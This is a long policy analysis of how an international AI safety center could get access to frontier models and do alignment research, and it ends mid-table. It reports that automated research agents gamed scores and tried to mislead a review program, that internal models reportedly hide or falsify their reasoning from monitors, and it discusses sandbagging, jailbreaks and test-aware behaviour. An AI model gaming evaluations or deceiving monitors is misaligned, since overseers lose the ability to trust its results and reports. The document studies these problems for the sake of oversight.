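A larger group of governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on November 9. Sources differ on who signed. Libnanews (2026) reported seven participating companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration stayed open to new signatures, which probably explains the extra states. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI appear in both official lists.

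The wording also varies between copies. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the urgent priorities, but the same sentence in the Canadian copy omits it.

The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and they name the network as a way to make methods and results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold tests and their results. This would help countries without much expertise. But Canada's institute has warned, in a paper on what evaluators should disclose, that public tests can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well because it has seen the answers.

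The declaration is weaker on access. Developers promise to support independent evaluation where it is proportionate to the risk, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements." A company that gives outside testers very little access today could continue to do so without breaking this promise. The companies also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training.

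Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed by November 10. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also notes that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

### What a center would add

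The network has no research staff of its own. The 70 contributors to the third exercise worked for their own governments' institutes, which can move them to other work when national priorities change. The United States helped lead the first exercise but did not take part in the next two, although it remained a member. A common institute could continue its research if one government lost interest, provided the others kept funding it.

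A shared budget would also change who can lead. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the third exercise, but Singapore ran the main tests. The UK coordinates the network, and its institute is the best-funded agency of its kind, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests joint funding for a secretariat and for members with fewer resources. This would cost far less than a laboratory and would fix part of the problem.

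The network's largest gap is research on making models safer. Its 2024 mission included research, but almost all its published joint work is about evaluation. The institutes have found that safeguards are weaker in some languages and that agents often mishandle risky tasks. Fixing these faults would take retraining experiments like those the proposed AI Safety Project could run. The UK funds some alignment research with partners through the Alignment Project, outside the network. A center that mainly wrote testing methods would duplicate what the network already does at low cost, so the case for a center depends on research into making models safer.

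Membership in the network gives no country a right to test frontier models. Even UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Government pressure can override that goodwill. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI pending a US review, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express). The UK later said it had secured access to the latest models. An international center would face the same risk unless the countries where developers are based agreed to guarantee its access.

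## What can a center achieve without special access to frontier models?

If no country guaranteed a center access to frontier models, it could still do mathematical work and use open-weight models and the commercial models that anyone can pay to use. That would allow a good deal of safety research, but the center would lack access to the newest models and to most of what the leading developers know about how they trained them.

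### Research that needs no developer's permission

Theoretical work needs the least access to frontier models. One open problem is what a model learns when two rules fit its training data equally well. Suppose the truthful answer in every training example was also the one raters liked best. The model could learn either to tell the truth or to please raters, and its answers during training would look the same either way. Researchers find it hard to predict which rule a model will learn under today's training methods.

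Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. If it works, researchers could estimate how likely each outcome is and try to steer training toward the one they want. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* includes this project and another, led by economists from Yale and MIT, that uses the theory of rules and incentives to study how to control AI systems. Both are still plans, without results. A theorem also holds only under its assumptions, which someone eventually has to check on real models.

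A center can do interpretability research on any open-weight model, because the model's weights are available to download. For example, researchers can record a model's internal numbers while it reads harmful requests and again while it reads harmless ones. The average difference between the two sets gives a pattern associated with refusing. Strengthening this pattern makes the model refuse more often, and removing it tends to make the model comply. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents combined this kind of editing with extra safety training to make Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model harder to jailbreak. Each attempt used the downloaded weights and about half an hour of training on one chip.

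A center could also train small models to have a chosen fault, then test remedies on them. Suppose it trains a model to recommend one brand of phone whenever a user mentions travel, then gives the model to ten teams without telling them about the fault. If three teams find it, the center learns something about how well the teams' methods work. It could not learn this from an ordinary model, because nobody has a full list of an ordinary model's faults.

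But an implanted fault may be easier to find or remove than one that arose during normal training. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing small models that already had the faults they wanted to study. For example, Google's Gemma-2-2B would state falsehoods under pressure even when it had the right answer.

Open-weight models are also good material for developing evaluations, as the national institutes found in their joint tests. Some of these evaluations measure serious dangers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. A fix reveals the vulnerability it repairs, and the model used this information to produce working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000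 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Z.ai cannot recall GLM-5.3 from people who have downloaded it, so this finding is useful even if closed models are more dangerous.

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, too. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the US institute, CAISI, tested it and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. UK AISI also ranked it first among the open-weight models it had tested. Anyone can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

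Claims about closed models are harder to verify than claims about open-weight ones, but a center could use open-weight models to develop tools such as a digital fingerprint, which shows whether a model in use is the one its developer tested. To test the fingerprint, one team could try to swap in a different model unnoticed while another tried to detect the swap. A fingerprint works the same way however capable the model is, so the tool should also work on closed frontier models. The center could use it to check a closed model only once the developer agreed to use it.

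### What the lag costs

A center that works on open-weight models studies systems some months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated this lag with an index that combines scores on many tests. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The test was lenient because an open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled data. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

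METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that public models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If this length doubles every four months, a model that is *L* months behind the frontier can complete tasks 2^(−*L*/4) times as long as the frontier model can. A center with a four-month lag therefore studies systems that can complete tasks half as long.

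The real lag is longer, because developers use their models internally before releasing them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. The period is probably shorter for many newer models, but outsiders often don't know exactly how long it is. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), OpenAI also seems to have used GPT-5.5 internally before release, and Anthropic seems to have done the same with Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

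These delays add up. If developers typically have a model for six weeks before releasing it, an open-weight model that matches the public frontier of four months ago matches what they had internally five and a half months ago. The table assumes that the best internal model can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours.

| What the center studies | Months behind the public frontier | Months of internal use | Total lag in months | Longest tasks the studied model manages |
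|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest public model, through a paid interface | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.3 hours |
| Newest public model, through a paid interface | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 hours |
| Best open-weight model | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 hours |
| Best open-weight model | 7 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 3.7 hours |
| Best open-weight model | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2.8 hours |
| Best open-weight model | 7 | 6 | 13 | 1.7 hours |

The rows with a seven-month lag may be more realistic for long tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from four months earlier (February 2026), but only as well on longer exercises as one from seven months earlier (November 2025). In October 2026, Epoch put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. The trend is unclear, because UK AISI's earlier internal tests had shown a wider gap of six to ten months.

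The table assumes that task length keeps doubling at a steady rate and that a lag in test scores means a similar lag in task length. If doubling took seven months instead of four, a center five and a half months behind would be limited to tasks of 9.3 hours rather than 6.2. Epoch also says its estimate of the lag may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading developers don't always release their most capable models.

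A paid interface removes most of the lag for research that needs only a model's answers. A center's location would probably not matter much. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no delay in the UK for any model that ranked highest on Epoch's index. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, but developers there could use it as soon as American developers could.

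The larger worry is that developers will stop releasing their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who say both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models internal permanently. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models internal if they can do AI research, while only 20% expected a public release.

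Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that the gap might widen because a public release requires safeguards, legal work and training for everyday uses, which slows a company that mainly wants its model to help build the next one. If progress also speeds up, each month of delay means a larger difference in capability. Patel proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Under such a rule, a center could test each model before its developer used it to build the next one.

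### Frontier models as research tools

A center can also use a frontier model as a research assistant for studying other models. The assistant needs to be capable, but it doesn't matter much if only its developer can inspect its internals.

The study by Chen and colleagues, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is the best example so far. They chose ten faults, including deception, jailbreaks, unsupported claims and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion). For each fault, they took an open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights and had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for a training method that would reduce it.

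Four agents first surveyed the existing research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model, and the agents could read one another's results before trying again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

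Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to perfect performance it closed. If a model resisted 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterward, the method had closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the results were combined with a geometric mean so that a method could not do well by neglecting one test. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, math or ability to follow instructions.

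The agents made progress on all ten faults. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human method, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic says the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception over several runs, compared with 20% for the methods of six researchers.

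The comparison was unequal because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and note that researchers at frontier companies, with more time and resources, might have done better. Kirchner works at Anthropic and Chen was in its fellowship program, so an independent replication would be valuable.

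A center could do this without special access. CAISI lists Opus 4.8 among publicly released models, the target models are free to download, and Chen and colleagues published their code and tests. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips and the other programs. The human researchers received $150 an hour, so a single eight-hour proposal cost up to $1,200.

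Only Anthropic could have run the study's second experiment. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set brought the model to 65% on a broad behavioral test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Customers can pay to use the finished Opus 4.8, but they can't get or retrain the early version.

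If agents can search for remedies this cheaply, good tests become more important. Chen and colleagues found that methods did not generalize when the agents worked toward a single test, and they expect people to keep choosing or building the tests. A center could specialize in this work, maintaining a varied collection of tests and keeping some secret from developers and their agents to make high scores more trustworthy.

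The agents need supervision as well. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that the study reported as successes came from these attempts, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

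Much alignment research has no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on such problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. For example, an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone could still write a convincing but subtly flawed argument that a new model has no hidden goals. A developer might then release the model with more confidence than it would have had without the research. A center should therefore trust its agents most on problems where it can measure success directly.

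Access to these tools could also get worse. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. Patel thinks it might be sensible for public models to refuse to help with such research. A center would then have weaker tools than the companies whose models it wants to make safer.

### Do findings carry over to newer models?

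Work on small or older models is worth much more if the results also hold for new ones. The evidence is mixed.

Chen and colleagues tried their agents' best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the original targets, and the improvements held. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and in almost every case they reduced the fault in simulated conversations where another model tried to provoke it.

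This is encouraging, but the larger models were small. The biggest targets had about 7 billion weights, so the larger models had at most about 33 billion, while Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about a trillion. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Mills describes this training as one of the main sources of recent capability gains and a reason models get better at cheating to earn a reward.

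An earlier Anthropic experiment gives a reason for doubt. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. According to a secondhand account by Tokenfeed, the agents came close to a perfect score in five days at a cost of $18,000. When Anthropic tried the winning method on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

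New abilities can also bring faults that older models could not exhibit. OpenAI built an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and it disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behavior that existing tests had missed. OpenAI explains that long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that tests designed for shorter tasks may not catch them. A center studying models that could work for only half as long would probably have missed this behavior too.

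Some methods may fail because newer models behave differently when observed. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, a safeguard that relies on reading a model's reasoning could work well on an open-weight model and fail on a newer one. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't examine the models, so a center could not easily find out how common the problem is.

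A center's remedy is therefore best treated as a candidate for developers to try. The trial may take little training. The winning solution in the experiment with the early version of Opus 4.8 used about 2,400 training examples, whereas published training recipes for open-weight models use hundreds of thousands or more. But the center would depend on developers to run the trial, check that fixing one fault had not made another worse, and report the result even if the remedy failed.

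### Questions that outsiders cannot answer

Outsiders usually cannot tell how training produced a model's behavior. If a commercial model flatters its users, the cause could be the text it first learned from, the ratings people gave its answers, or rewards it received later. To find out, a researcher would compare saved versions of the model from each stage, or retrain it with one of these removed. Open weights provide only the final version. A few developers publish more, such as the Allen Institute for AI, which releases training data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models. A center could learn a lot about how flattery arises in Olmo, but the leading companies use different data and methods, so the cause in their models might be different.

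Outsiders also can't measure what a closed model could do without its safeguards. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a paying customer doesn't learn whether the model could have carried out the attack. Developers can find out because they keep versions without the usual safety training and filters. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used such versions of Mythos Preview to measure the model's underlying capabilities.

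They also point out that developers may give internal models access to training systems, security controls and safety tests. How a model behaves with that access can matter more than how it answers customers, especially if it is helping to build its successor. A center would have to rely on the developer's account of this behavior or negotiate privileged access, as an outside tester might.

People who have seen inside the companies disagree about how much outsiders miss. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that some employees moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI after learning how their company trains its models. Others said the confidential information made little difference. Knowing early what a model can do may be useful in itself. OpenAI finished the first stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before its release, and outside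 researchers could have used that time to prepare tests for a much more capable model.

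## How could an international center get access to frontier models?

Some safety questions require access to a frontier model's internals, unreleased versions or training records, and a center would have to negotiate for these. The agreement would need to settle what researchers may do with the model, where they may do it, and who can hold back their findings. The developer's consent may not be enough, because its home government can also intervene, as the UK found in September 2026.

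### From black-box use to full weights

Researchers were debating outside access before most of the current arrangements existed. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) listed what outside researchers need, including the ability to retrain a model and access to its earlier versions and internal states. It also noted that a developer can offer the version from the first stage of training through an API (an interface for sending requests to a program) without handing over the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites Bucknall and Trager (2023) and Casper and colleagues (2024) for the view that existing APIs were too shallow and inflexible for much of this research.

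*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds a grey-box level between black-box and white-box access. The table follows this scheme, with separate rows for ordinary customers and for a copy of the weights.

| Access | What researchers can do | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Public black-box | Use the released product | Tests of ordinary use, after release |
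| Extended black-box | Use unreleased models, saved versions from training and versions without safety training; read the model's raw reasoning | Tests of dangerous capabilities before release; comparisons between stages of training |
| Grey-box | See the probability of each possible next word and some internal states; retrain the model on their own data | More precise measurements; attempts to bring out hidden abilities |
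| White-box | See and change all internal states; choose how retraining adjusts the weights | Interpretability; the most thorough search for hidden faults |
| Copy of the weights | All of the above, on the center's own chips | Long studies that the developer can't observe or cut short |

Grey-box access matters most for rare behavior. If a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a black-box tester who tries 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. A grey-box researcher can see the model's probabilities and calculate how likely that reply is without waiting for it to appear.

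Ho and colleagues are largely right that evaluations can work through an interface, provided it gives evaluators more access than customers get. Casper and colleagues, cited by Charnock and colleagues, found that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause unwanted behavior.

Interpretability research requires using a model's weights, but a center could do much of it without having a copy. Through a suitable API, researchers can study the model's internal states while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The older models that Ho and colleagues had in mind are enough for inventing a method, but a researcher who wants to know whether the newest model conceals something has to examine that model.

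Researchers also need time and information. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should get "appropriate" access, and at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They have often had much less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, records that UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, and that the nonprofit SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or find out why a result looks strange. During a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one outsiders tested.

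Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the level of access to the risk, with black-box access for minor updates and white-box access when a model is far more capable than its predecessors or a launch depends on the evaluation results. This would suit a center because it could limit its hardest negotiations to a few models.

### Voluntary agreements

National institutes get most of their access through voluntary agreements. A developer lets the institute run its own tests on an unreleased model, and the two discuss the results before launch. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign such agreements with the American and British institutes.

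Outside testers can get fairly deep access. OpenAI says testers in cybersecurity and biosafety have used its models both with and without safeguards, and that several organizations have read the models' raw reasoning. Reading the reasoning helped them look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

One outside group can also get such access from several rival companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR said the companies' redactions had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. This is good evidence that competitors will cooperate with an evaluator they trust. But METR is small and American, and companies might be less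 willing to trust an organization that answers to dozens of governments.

Voluntary agreements are quick to make because they don't require a new law. They are also easy to end, so a center that planned a three-year study around one company's model could lose access halfway through.

### Secure research environments

A center could get deeper access by sending its code to the model. Statistics offices use similar arrangements to let economists study confidential tax records. For an AI model, the process could work as follows:

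1. Researchers write their program and test it on an open-weight model.
2. They submit it to a computing environment that holds the frontier model's weights and has no internet connection.
3. A reviewer checks that the program matches the agreed study plan.
4. The program runs, and the environment logs each operation.
5. A reviewer examines the results and releases only what the agreement allows, such as counts and averages.

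Limiting the size of the results protects the weights well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the environment releases at most 10 megabytes a day, a thief would need about 274 years to copy out the whole model.

The same limit does little to protect other secrets. Ten megabytes can hold more than a million words, which is more than enough to describe the developer's training methods. Over a few weeks, the limit also allows out enough answers that someone could train an imitation of the model on them. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the probabilities of possible next words can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. So someone has to read the results before they leave.

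If the reviewer works for the developer, the center also needs protection against interference. Two technical tools could help. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read, so a center could run a secret test without showing the developer the questions. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation was done correctly, and the center could check it without seeing the confidential data. According to Charnock and colleagues, these tools probably need to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. For now, a center would have to depend mainly on ordinary servers, logs and contracts.

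### Embedded evaluators

A center's staff could also work inside the developer. Until recently, such visits were usually short. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. METR also lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which researchers tried to defeat the systems that monitor the companies' agents. The researchers found new weaknesses both times.

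In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

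#### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

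Anthropic has since given six METR researchers much broader access. They have company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly like those Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

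METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. It is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

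Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent of it, for example by owning no shares in the company and taking no money from it. Accenture's paid work does not meet that standard, so it may apply only to some evaluators. A publicly funded center could meet the standard more easily than most private firms.

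#### OpenAI's arrangement

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, which can include source code, training data and saved versions of models.

Apollo, METR and Transluce each have a narrower task at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information,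 but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

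Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, a center would need written rules on what employees may tell its researchers, so that they can answer questions without risking their jobs.

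Embedded work still has a large advantage over testing through an interface. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about untested settings. An embedded researcher can compare the results with records of how the model behaved when employees used it for real work.

### An example: studying an unreleased model

A center could, for example, combine a secure environment with an embedded researcher to find out whether an unreleased model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

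The center first develops its method on an open-weight model. It writes 1,000 pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they look like a test. Its program uses these pairs to find a pattern associated with being tested, much as researchers find the pattern for refusals. The program then removes this pattern while the model does 500 other tasks on which it could cheat.

**Who holds the weights?** The developer keeps the weights on its own servers. It also records a digital fingerprint of the version under study.

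The center's embedded researcher runs the code on the developer's chips, and one of the developer's engineers helps when something breaks. If the developer does not allow outsiders to run code, the engineer runs it instead, and the center checks the logs to make sure that nobody changed the code.

Suppose the model normally cheats on 20 of the 500 tasks, but on 55 after the program removes the pattern. The rise from 4% to 11% suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it treated the tasks as tests. Any damage to a model's internals might make it cheat more, so the researcher also removes a random pattern of the same size as a check.

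The counts leave the environment, but the pattern stays inside because publishing it would reveal part of the architecture. The pattern is a list of numbers, and its length matches the width of the network.

Before the center publishes a report, its research director decides whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The developer then has perhaps ten working days to ask the center to remove customer data or design details, with a reason for each request. It cannot have the 11% figure removed just because the figure is embarrassing. If a redaction weakens the evidence, the center discloses this in the published report. An arbiter whom both sides chose in advance settles disputes.

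The center also needs the developer to keep the model version it studied, or nobody will be able to repeat the work. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* notes that developers often make older models unavailable after releasing new ones.

Existing agreements would permit parts of this study. Goodfire specializes in interpretability and will analyze models at OpenAI during training, but thezvi reports that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Under Transluce's terms, the center could not publish its result while the model remained internal. METR's publication rights at Anthropic come closest to what the center would need.

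### Legal powers

A legal right of access would make a center less dependent on developers' goodwill, and the European Union has given its own regulator such a right. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information the Commission has requested is insufficient. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models.

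Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, that is up to €600 million. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce these rules.

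The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. If it appointed a center's researchers, they could get access to frontier models, but the center would also face the drawbacks of working for a regulator.

The power is also too narrow for much safety research. It covers compliance and systemic risks, so the Commission could hardly use it to obtain a model for a three-year study of how deception develops during training. The Act also largely excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's power over an unreleased model is doubtful. A developer that strongly objected could keep its model out of Europe.

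A center would have only the legal powers its members granted it. Members where developers are based could offer the most, because a company cannot avoid their laws by not selling there. But those countries can also forbid developers from giving the center access.

### How UK AISI lost access and regained it

UK AISI had been testing American models before release for years when, in June 2026, the United States blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported on June 27 that Anthropic could again supply Mythos to some trusted US firms, two weeks after the block. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, the restrictions followed the discovery of a jailbreak and also applied to foreign employees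 of American AI companies.

On September 1, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved organizations that did not include UK AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic did not explain why, but it had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

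Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

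On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day, Narayan said publicly that the UK had worked with the US government to keep pre-release access to the most powerful models.

Some of this is on the record. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1. He also said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Narayan confirmed the renewed access in his own name, but he told Bloomberg that the UK "will be able to" test the latest models, so it is unclear whether it had received Mythos 5.1 by then.

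Accounts of the US request that AI developers not share models, and of its reversal, rest on press reports. Business Standard reports that Politico cited an unnamed US official and that an unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relies on the Telegraph for its account of the reversal and adds that spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

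The reason for Anthropic's decision is also uncertain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the US request as the cause. This is plausible, but Minval Politika describes it as an unconfirmed suspicion among some British officials. UK AISI had early access to Astra, so there was no complete ban. The unnamed US official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, so perhaps the government had already finished reviewing Astra.

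### What this means for a center with many members

The UK is a close intelligence ally of the United States, with an experienced institute and a minister who could raise the matter in Washington. It still went at least several weeks without access to a model it wanted to test. NDTV Profit reports that Narayan said a summit with King Charles III helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said countries that rely on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

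A center would probably have a harder time getting access. The United States would have to consider every member state, and might share only what it would trust the least trusted member with. Access would be even harder to get if the members included countries the United States regards as rivals. A center would also need a member government to lobby for it, and that government might prefer to secure access for its own institute first.

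Even a temporary review can considerably shorten the center's time with a model. If a developer finishes a model six weeks before launch and the US government reviews it for the first four, the center gets two weeks, half the 20 business days in the EU's code.

If the United States joined, the founding agreement could set a deadline for American reviews, let the center test a model at the same time as the US institute, and require written reasons for any refusal of access. It could also guarantee access for approved researchers regardless of nationality. The US government would probably insist on a national security exception, so the agreement would make arbitrary refusals harder but not impossible. If the United States stayed outside, the center should plan its core research around models that no government can withdraw.

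### How far the arrangements meet the objections

Developers worry that someone will steal their weights, train an imitation on their models' answers, or learn trade secrets. Governments also worry about theft and have export rules to enforce. No arrangement resolves all of these objections.

| Arrangement | Theft of weights | Imitation | Trade secrets | Export rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
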